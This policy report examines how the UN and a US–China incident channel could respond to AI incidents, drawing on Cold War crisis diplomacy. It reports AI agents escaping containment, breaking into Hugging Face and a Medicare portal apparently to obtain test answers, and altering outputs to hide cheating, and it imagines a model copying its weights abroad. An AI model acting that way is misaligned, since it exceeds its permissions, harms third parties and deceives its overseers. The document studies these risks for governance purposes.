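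The Security Council has occasionally avoided a veto by calling a decision procedural. In 1959 it sent a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos despite a Soviet vote against, after the Council's president ruled that setting up a subcommittee was a procedural matter. The Soviet Union called this illegal. A similar group could collect documents about an AI incident, but it could not force an unwilling great power to open a laboratory.

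When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter. Under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours if nine Council members or a majority of UN members request it. No permanent member can veto the request. The Assembly can then recommend steps, including the use of force, but cannot order them.

Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Five days later, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not. An emergency session had more effect in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed calls for a halt to the fighting over the Suez Canal. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, which gave the invaders a more dignified way to leave. But the United States was also putting heavy financial pressure on Britain, and the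 vote might have achieved little without it.

### October 1962: evidence and a pause

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of crisis diplomacy at the UN. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would block further weapons shipments. The Security Council met the next day. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, happened to hold the presidency that month, so he chaired the debate about his own government's missiles.

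On 25 October the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, asked Zorin whether the missiles existed. Zorin refused to answer, and Stevenson had large aerial photographs of the launch sites brought into the chamber. The Council never voted on a resolution, but the photographs made the Soviet position much harder to defend in front of other governments, even though Stevenson had a credibility problem. In April 1961 he had unknowingly shown the UN a picture of a bomber that the CIA had painted to look like a defecting Cuban pilot's.

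On 24 October the acting Secretary-General, U Thant, made a more private appeal. He sent Kennedy and Khrushchev identical messages, asking the Soviet Union to suspend arms shipments and the United States to suspend its blockade for two or three weeks. Khrushchev accepted, but Kennedy did not, because work on the missiles already in Cuba could have continued. The next day U Thant asked only that Soviet ships stay away from the blockade line for a few days and that American ships avoid a confrontation. Both leaders agreed.

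American officials had suggested that U Thant make this second appeal, because Khrushchev could more easily stop his ships for the UN than for the US Navy. Its effect is hard to measure, because Khrushchev had already ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back, and he and Kennedy later settled the crisis directly. But Kennedy was prepared to use the method again. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared for U Thant to propose publicly that the missiles in Cuba and American missiles in Turkey both be removed. Kennedy could then have accepted the trade as the Secretary-General's proposal rather than a Soviet one.

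The UN was less successful at inspection. Fidel Castro refused to let its inspectors into Cuba, so the United States used planes and ships to count the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet vessels. An AI model leaving a country would be harder to detect than those missiles were.

### The Baruch Plan

UN rule-making had already failed badly with atomic energy. In January 1946 the General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to propose controls. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the commission with the United States' plan. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment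 of a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

They disagreed about three things:

- **Inspection.** The Americans would not trust a ban that nobody could check in a country as closed as the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as spies who would interfere with the economy and find military targets.
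- **The timing of disarmament.** Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building some.
- **The veto.** The United States could count on a majority at the UN in 1946, so the Soviet Union regarded majority decisions as American ones.

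Dean Acheson, who had helped prepare an earlier version of the American plan, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless because nobody could punish a great power without going to war with it, whatever the voting rules. On 30 December the commission approved the plan's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in 1948.

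Historians disagree about whether either side wanted an agreement. The United States tested atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and Stalin was already building his own. By then it was probably too late for the early offer Bohr had urged during the war. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites but owns no mines and leaves punishment to the Security Council.

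A similar plan for AI would run into the same disputes. Ownership would be harder to settle, because one government held all the bombs in 1946, while companies in at least two countries now own frontier models and sell them to millions of customers. The United States proposed the world authority in 1946 but led the opposition to one in 2026.

### The Council's first meetings on AI

Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments not to use it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. That December, Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting on subjects including hate speech and disinformation. The United States convened the second formal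 meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired it.

On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate open to all UN members. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, listed loss of human control among the main risks. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, mentioned miscalculation and unintended escalation, and that Somalia's president worried about "digital colonialism". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

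According to Torre News' *Russia cautions against AI ‘arms race’* (2025), Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, compared an AI race to an arms race that could endanger humanity's existence, but called it premature to bring the subject to the Security Council. He preferred forums that include more countries, though those forums cannot give binding orders.

These debates let governments state their positions but hardly prepared them for an emergency. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that speakers in the 2025 debate covered so many subjects that the Council would need to narrow its focus if it wanted to do more.

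### 23 September 2026

Under France's presidency in September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot later said in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he had called the meeting because of the summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. A European diplomat told The Straits Times that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war.

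Barrot's article also shows how easily a disputed explanation becomes the official one. He writes that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercise, which is close to OpenAI's explanation but not to METR's. The difference hardly mattered in September, but a mistake about motive could matter a great deal in a dispute over whether somebody had ordered an attack.

Bengio spoke first and told the ambassadors that agents had escaped containment, worked together to attack other systems and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also said the race was a product of the companies' own choices and denied that they were trapped in it: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for governments to license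 frontier AI.

Sam Altman, who attended in person, warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and said OpenAI had previously slowed its own work over safety concerns. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that he also recalled that rival countries had sometimes cooperated over a powerful new technology.

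Dario Amodei made the most specific requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reports that he called AI the most important security issue facing the world. He was asking governments to regulate both his company and its competitors. This could benefit his company, which is already ahead of most of them, but the requests may still be good ones.

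Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, was less worried about powerful AI than about its unequal distribution. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because American models had more restrictions on security work. The case is hard to sort into two national camps, since an American company's agents attacked a Franco-American company that used Chinese software to fight them off.

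The governments then disagreed about whether to make rules. Barrot compared AI to the atom and wanted international regulation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios said concerns about control did not justify pausing AI or building a new global structure around it (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He thought the UN should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise.

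China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Emergency response bears most directly on a crisis, but he did not commit China to anything specific. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and international talks to work by consensus among governments, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That position was closer to the United States' than to China's. Russia and the United States had therefore both made clear that they opposed a global regulator, and either could veto one as a permanent member.

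Journalists at the meeting reported no resolution or joint statement. Barrot still describes the meeting as the first step of an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is "irreversible". He may be right, but the UN's atomic energy commission also had a promising first meeting, and it failed to agree on international control of atomic energy.

### The Panel, the Dialogue and the November debate

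Most of the UN's continuing work on AI takes place outside the Security Council. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all governments can discuss that evidence and their policies. Neither can give orders, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI.

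Days before the September meeting, the Panel concluded that the attack on Hugging Face gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such systems under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The finding helped the Council because ambassadors did not have to rely only on the companies, but it came about two months after the attack. The Panel usually summarises research, and in a crisis it would need engineers on call, secure computers and access to private logs. Its restriction to civilian AI could also cause trouble, since the first question about an unexplained intrusion may be whether an army was behind it.

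The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, when Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres warned of military AI, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by business and by rivalry between states, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The Iranian newspaper Javan reports that he also asked for direct lines of communication to prevent miscalculation. India's ambassador was more worried about terrorists misusing AI and insisted that the use of AI in conflicts should respect sovereignty, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

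On 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council's informal group of experts on technology and security held its first meeting, which may be the most useful news for a future crisis. In September, the NYU Center had complained that the Council had no organised access to technical advice and no good way to settle responsibility for AI incidents. A group of experts who already know each other could help with the first problem. The same item reports, as a warning for rule-makers, that about 100 countries had failed in Geneva the previous week to start negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

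### An imagined escape

Suppose a model copies its own weights out of an American data centre, which no model is known to have done by late 2026. Copies running on rented and stolen computers in thirty countries disrupt the software of a port in Indonesia and part of a payment system in China. Chinese engineers trace some of the traffic to the United States.

In the first twelve hours, the UN can do almost nothing useful. The developer, internet providers and the owners of infected computers have to find the copies and cut them off, and the two governments may contact each other directly. Indonesia's ambassador writes to the Council's president under Article 35, or China itself asks for a meeting.

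**Between hours 12 and 24**, the Secretary-General sends identical messages to Washington and Beijing, as U Thant did to Washington and Moscow in 1962. In them he asks China not to retaliate for 72 hours. He asks the United States to have the developer preserve its records, tell everyone how to recognise copies of the system and put its engineers in touch with Chinese ones. He can do this without a vote or a finding about who is to blame. A Chinese leader who wanted to wait could present the delay as respect for the UN rather than weakness. The appeal would do little to restrain a leader who wanted to strike, or one who believed a second attack was minutes away.

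On the second day, the Council meets, but its members do not agree on the facts. When they do agree, it can move quickly, as it did when it condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. The Council can invite anyone it considers able to supply information, so the developer's chief engineer explains what happened. If the American government publicly endorses her account, it will face consequences for changing its story later.

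A public meeting can also make things worse by committing both sides to accusations. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, the United States played recordings of the pilot to the Council and argued that he had given no warning. Days later, American officials revised their transcript, and the new version showed that he had reported firing cannon bursts. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on the incident. It also secretly recovered the flight recorders and hid them until after the Cold War. In 1993 a UN aviation agency used them to finish an investigation it had begun ten years earlier.

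Over the rest of the first week, diplomats draft a resolution. All fifteen Security Council members might support a call for states to remove copies from computers on their own territory, because hardly anyone gains from leaving them there. China then adds a call for an investigation inside the American data centre, and the United States vetoes the text because it fears that investigators would learn how an unreleased model works. Until its experts have seen the logs, China will not vote for a resolution that calls the escape an accident. A shorter text that leaves out both points might pass in a day or two.

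If the Security Council doesn't order a clean-up of the escaped copies, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency session and recommend one. That could do more good than its votes on wars usually do, since most governments would want to follow the advice and might only need to know what to look for. How much a week's delay matters depends on how fast the system spreads. In a week, 1,000 copies would grow to about 5,000 if they doubled every three days, but to fewer than 1,200 if they doubled every month.

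In the second to fourth weeks, the Secretary-General tries to establish facts that both sides can accept. He already has a mechanism for doing this with chemical weapons. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, UN investigators who were already in the city took samples and reported 26 days later that somebody had used sarin. Their mandate did not let them say who. The Secretary-General has no comparable mechanism for AI, so he would have to assemble a team and get American permission for it to read the developer's records.

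A neutral team that checked a government's logs could make them much stronger evidence, even if it could not settle everything. In the earlier example of a suspicious intrusion into a Chinese network, which uses invented numbers, officials in Beijing ended up at 92% for a state attack and 6% for a runaway agent. Logs that multiplied the odds of a runaway agent by seven would raise its probability to only about 31%. If independent experts could detect most forgeries, so that a guilty government could pass off false logs 1% of the time instead of 10%, the same logs would multiply the odds by 70 and raise the probability to about 82%.

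After the first month, the two countries argue over compensation and whether the United States is legally responsible for what a private company's system did. The Council could recommend that they take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but the court could hear the case only if both agreed.

The procedure would be much the same if the model had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, except that China would probably be the one to veto an investigation. If it had escaped from South Korea or Canada, the permanent members might well agree to order one. The Security Council's strongest powers therefore apply most easily to countries that build few of the leading models.

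### Should the UN be able to give orders?

Supporters of binding powers point out that an escaped system can harm countries that had no say in how a company tested it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres wants common minimum standards for frontier systems, common ways to check their risks, and independent oversight. He compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust after governments held the makers to account.

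The Council could legally do part of this without a new treaty. In 2001 it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, and in 2004 it ordered them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It could likewise require all states to make AI developers report escapes. Such an order would be less sweeping than the Baruch Plan, because laboratories would keep their owners and each government would police its own companies.

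Opponents doubt that the UN knows enough to govern AI. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Models change every few months, and a rule that took three years to negotiate might be out of date before it took effect. His remedy, more expertise in national governments, is sensible, but it does not protect a country whose neighbour has neither the expertise nor the wish to use it. A lack of understanding is also a poor reason to let developers carry on without rules.

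India and Pakistan objected to the Council's 2004 order on weapons, arguing that fifteen governments should not write laws for everyone else. The objection would be stronger for an order on AI, because the United States and China could use the veto to protect their own companies while the Council gave orders to countries with hardly any AI companies. The General Assembly is fairer, but it can only make recommendations.

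The NYU Center favours adapting existing arrangements because it thinks the Security Council's permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for AI. It suggests regular briefings, more use of existing expert groups and a clearer idea of when AI threatens peace. It also argues that repeating a principle such as human control in debates can slowly turn it into customary law. Such law might matter in ten years, but it would be little help to a Secretary-General with a few hours to write to two presidents.

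To mediate in an AI crisis, a UN Secretary-General would need a technical team whose findings both sides would read, and the trust of both sides' leaders. U Thant had enough trust in 1962 to get answers from both Kennedy and Khrushchev within about a day. Guterres has campaigned for AI rules that Trump openly rejects. Although the campaign may have made him a more effective advocate, it may also have made Washington less willing to accept him as a mediator. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide how far to continue the campaign.

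## Direct warning channels between governments

In the first hours of an incident, two governments may need to talk before they need a mediator. A hotline gives them a fast and secure way to exchange messages, while a notification agreement obliges a government to send a message when certain things happen. Governments can have one without the other. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is so far a promise to set up a line, and neither government has published any duty to use it.

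### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the Biden administration left office without holding another. Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. According to The Straits Times, they discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

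On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, who leads China's economic negotiations, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc wrote the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two had not discussed chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. On 24 September China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

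Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China published its own list the next day. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

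| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence" (SI). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference doesn't matter if both sides mean AI in general, but a strict reading of "SI incident" would exclude every incident so far, since none involved a superhuman system.

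Trump did not treat the agreement as a step towards regulation. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit he said he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". Bessent was more ambitious, saying the talks could cover both the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups and how to respond to uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

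In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations at a technical level but nothing to announce, and called the matter "still a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

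Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that nobody announced a major breakthrough. Back in Washington the next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The only guardrail his officials described was the unwritten understanding about human control of military decisions.

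### Is the channel working yet?

By early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue. Yonhap had interpreted the promised November exchange as probably meaning the leaders' own meeting. If so, the dialogue was part of a conversation that lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan. Technical officials may also have met privately, as Rubio said they had earlier.

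There is no public sign that the channel works. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Published accounts of the meeting do not explain these points either. The governments may be keeping the details secret, but more likely they have not settled them.

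### What earlier agreements required

The Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly the superpowers communicated. The US government needed roughly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on the radio partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It was a pair of teleprinters that sent text, though people remember it as a red telephone.

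The table compares this line with two later agreements and the new channel.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | Who must send it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | An emergency, not defined | Nobody | The receiving side promptly gives the message to its leader |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war | Either government | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless or destroy it |
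| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect another country's safety | The government with jurisdiction over the site | The government sends updates and answers questions |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | An AI incident, not defined | Not published | Not published |

The 1963 hotline proved useful even though neither government was required to use it. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel could likewise let governments explain defensive steps that look threatening from outside, such as a sudden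 military alert after a cyberattack.

The 1971 agreement is the best model for an incident whose cause nobody knows. It also required each side to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of war. Governments therefore had to report things they did not understand. A rule that covered only a country's own accidents would be much less useful for AI, since officials might spend days finding out whose agent caused an incident.

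After Chernobyl, governments took five months to write and adopt the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Two of its features would suit AI well. A government has to report accidents at private sites within its jurisdiction as well as its own, and it can give an assumed cause if it hasn't established the real one. It must notify the countries in danger, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and keep a contact point available at all times. But the convention lets each government judge whether an accident could matter to its neighbours, so one that wants to avoid embarrassment has some room to keep quiet.

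### Calls that nobody answered

Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record than the Moscow hotline. The two presidents got a direct line in 1998. The Straits Times notes that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take his calls.

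On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship blown off course, but the United States saw espionage. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The case uncomfortably resembles an AI incident in which two governments disagree about whether it was an accident and their defence ministers do not discuss it.

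The refusals probably had several causes, none of which better equipment would remove. Chinese officials may not have dared to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position. Some in Beijing also object to crisis lines in principle, because they think the lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. Silence can also be a way of showing anger.

In the calls of 2001 and 2023, Prueher and Austin wanted to discuss an event that both sides already knew about. An AI warning would give the receiving government new information, such as that an agent is loose in its hospitals, and the government would benefit even if it never replied. Delivering a warning therefore takes less goodwill than coordinating a response, but somebody has to be on duty to read the message and have permission to act on it.

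### What counts as a serious incident?

Experts interviewed by VOA differed on which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Medicare's statistics portal would meet Triolo's criterion but not Chan's, because that agent disrupted nothing.

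A low threshold for warnings could produce too many messages for anyone to read carefully, while a high one might delay a warning until after the damage. Nuclear regulators deal with this by grading events on a seven-level international scale, introduced in 1990. Countries are supposed to report anything at level 2 or above within 24 hours. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also recommends classifying AI incidents, according to The Straits Times. The two governments could, for example, list minor intrusions once a week, report within hours any agent that is still active, and telephone at once about anything that involves nuclear forces. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident in nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

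She also divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments would treat the two very differently, but the threshold should not depend on which kind of incident it is, because the sender may not know. A threshold based on what the agent has reached and whether it is still active would be easier to apply in the first hour.

A voluntary system would probably miss many incidents. Suppose that a warning costs the sender E in embarrassment and revealed secrets. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that the victim finds the intrusion anyway and suspects an attack, which costs the sender D. A government that considers only its own interests will send the warning if

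p × D > E

If D = 100 and E = 10, the government warns only when the chance of discovery is above 10%. Victims with poor defences are the least likely to discover an intrusion, so they would get the fewest warnings. An agreed duty to report gives the government another reason to warn, because if it is caught hiding an incident, it has also broken the agreement.

### Companies have to report first

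A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, a perfect channel between governments could have cut at most the last 30 days from the delay, because OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion before then.

American reporting rules have gaps. A California law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws mainly cover catastrophic harm, so an agent that quietly copies files abroad might not count, and neither sets up a way to warn the Chinese government. In China, regulations in force since November 2025 give operators as little as an hour to report serious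 cybersecurity incidents. They were written for attacks on the operator's own network, but an escaped agent may do its damage on somebody else's.

Companies may delay reporting a problem because they fear lawsuits and regulation, and because the staff who find it want to understand it first. A workable rule would require a short report within a day of discovery and a fuller one later, and would penalise silence more heavily than a false alarm. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher quoted by The Straits Times, sees the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan.

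### Who answers, and whether the message is genuine

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. An engineer can judge within minutes whether an address or a piece of code matters, which a diplomat probably can't do. But engineers cannot order a military alert to stop, so the staff would also need a quick route to the leadership. The American and Soviet governments solved part of this problem in 1987 by agreeing to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where staff on duty day and night exchanged messages in fixed formats. Most of the messages were routine, which gave the staff practice before they had to handle an emergency.

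Officials responsible for trade, including Bessent and He Lifeng, have led the public discussions so far. Their involvement gives the subject powerful sponsors but also ties it to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If Beijing broke off trade talks over the new chip rules, an incident channel run by the same officials might stop working too. The two armed forces have promised a separate memorandum on crisis communication. An AI incident could fall under both channels, so each side would need to decide in advance which one to use.

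The staff must also know that a message is genuine. An AI agent that had broken into a ministry's email could send a false warning, and an official's voice is now easy to imitate convincingly. The 1963 hotline used written text and secret one-time codes, which each government delivered to the other through its embassy. Operators sent test messages every hour and had a radio link as a second route. A modern line could use digital signatures on separate equipment that an escaped agent couldn't reach through ordinary networks, although precautions like these confirm only who sent a message, not whether it is true.

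### How much to reveal

The information needed to stop an agent is much less sensitive than the information needed to prove why it acted. An initial warning could give the time of the intrusion, the computers affected, the addresses the agent used, whether it is still active and how to recognise its files, without revealing the model's weights, its training methods or a full transcript. Chan suggested that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

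Even a short warning can reveal information that a government may want to keep secret. If the United States tells China about an unknown flaw in a Chinese server, American spies may lose a way into it, so the National Security Agency would have a reason to object. China would face the same conflict over flaws in American servers. It would help if both governments agreed beforehand that safety warnings take priority over spying, although outsiders could not check whether an intelligence agency had blocked a warning.

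The receiving government could also misuse a warning by publishing it to embarrass the sender or by sharing the technical details with its own hackers. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The governments could agree to keep first messages confidential for a fixed time and not to treat them as admissions of legal responsibility.

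### Three test cases

Suppose an American company finds that its agent entered a Chinese provincial health database during a test last week and read some files. This should be the easiest case, because the company knows what happened and nobody has died. The company tells an American agency, which sends the addresses and a description of the flaw to Beijing the same day. Chinese technicians use the message to find the intrusion and fix the flaw.

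The warning is useful even if Chinese officials doubt parts of the explanation. The process is weakest at the start, because the company has to notice the problem and American law has to require it to report. If the channel used only Chan's threshold of serious harm, Washington would also be free to say nothing.

**A fast-spreading agent of unknown origin.** China and the United States both find copies of an agent on thousands of computers. It runs on an open-weight Chinese model and receives instructions through rented American servers, so each government has some reason to suspect the other. If each had to report only its own accidents, neither would report this one, because neither knows that it is responsible. Under a rule like the one in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which also covers unexplained incidents, both would report it at once.

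American cloud companies might recognise the accounts behind the servers, while Chinese engineers know the model better. If the number of infected computers doubled every twelve hours, it would grow from 1,000 to 16,000 during a two-day delay. The staff would therefore need authority to share technical details without waiting for a political decision.

A government could attack a rival's power company with an AI agent and report the attack as an accident. How much weight the victim should give this report depends largely on when it arrives. An attacker seldom wants to warn the victim while the operation is still secret, because the victim would then end it. Once the victim has found the agent, the attacker loses very little by claiming an accident.

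To use invented figures, suppose a government whose AI system escaped by accident sends an early warning 60% of the time, and a government that attacked deliberately does so 10% of the time. After the victim discovers the intrusion, the first government claims an accident 90% of the time and the second 80%. If the victim initially thinks an attack is twice as likely as an accident, an early warning raises the probability of an accident from 33% to 75%, while a late claim raises it only to 36%. Honest governments therefore have a good reason to warn quickly, although a clever attacker could send an early warning about a minor intrusion to draw attention away from a larger one.

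A government can also mislead others by staying silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Most of the scientific evidence pointed to the southern Urals, near Russia's Mayak nuclear plant. Russia, a party to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, denied that an accident had happened there. Investigators could use wind patterns to trace the ruthenium back towards its source, but an AI agent that routes its traffic through several countries is harder to trace. A warning channel therefore cannot replace an affected state's own ability to detect and trace intrusions.

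### Is a line without rules worth having?

A sceptic would call the present agreement symbolic. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could therefore still look like an attack. A line without rules may even make things slightly worse, because officials who expect a warning could take silence as evidence of hostile intent.

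Defenders of the agreement can answer that the Moscow hotline also began with hardly any rules. The duty to report nuclear accidents came eight years later, and the risk reduction centres in 1987. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

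This answer is only partly convincing, because the hotlines with China also began as limited arrangements and several of them stayed limited. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for cybercrime disputes, but there is no well-known case of it calming a crisis. The Moscow hotline had working equipment within about ten weeks of the agreement, and its operators tested it every hour. The new US–China channel was agreed about ten weeks ago, and no test has been announced.

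Governments also have models for adding rules gradually. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how to behave when their ships met at sea, and their officers met regularly to review incidents. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). American and Chinese engineers could likewise begin by discussing old incidents that no longer embarrass anyone and asking which should have triggered a warning. They could do that without agreeing on chips, Taiwan or who is winning the race.
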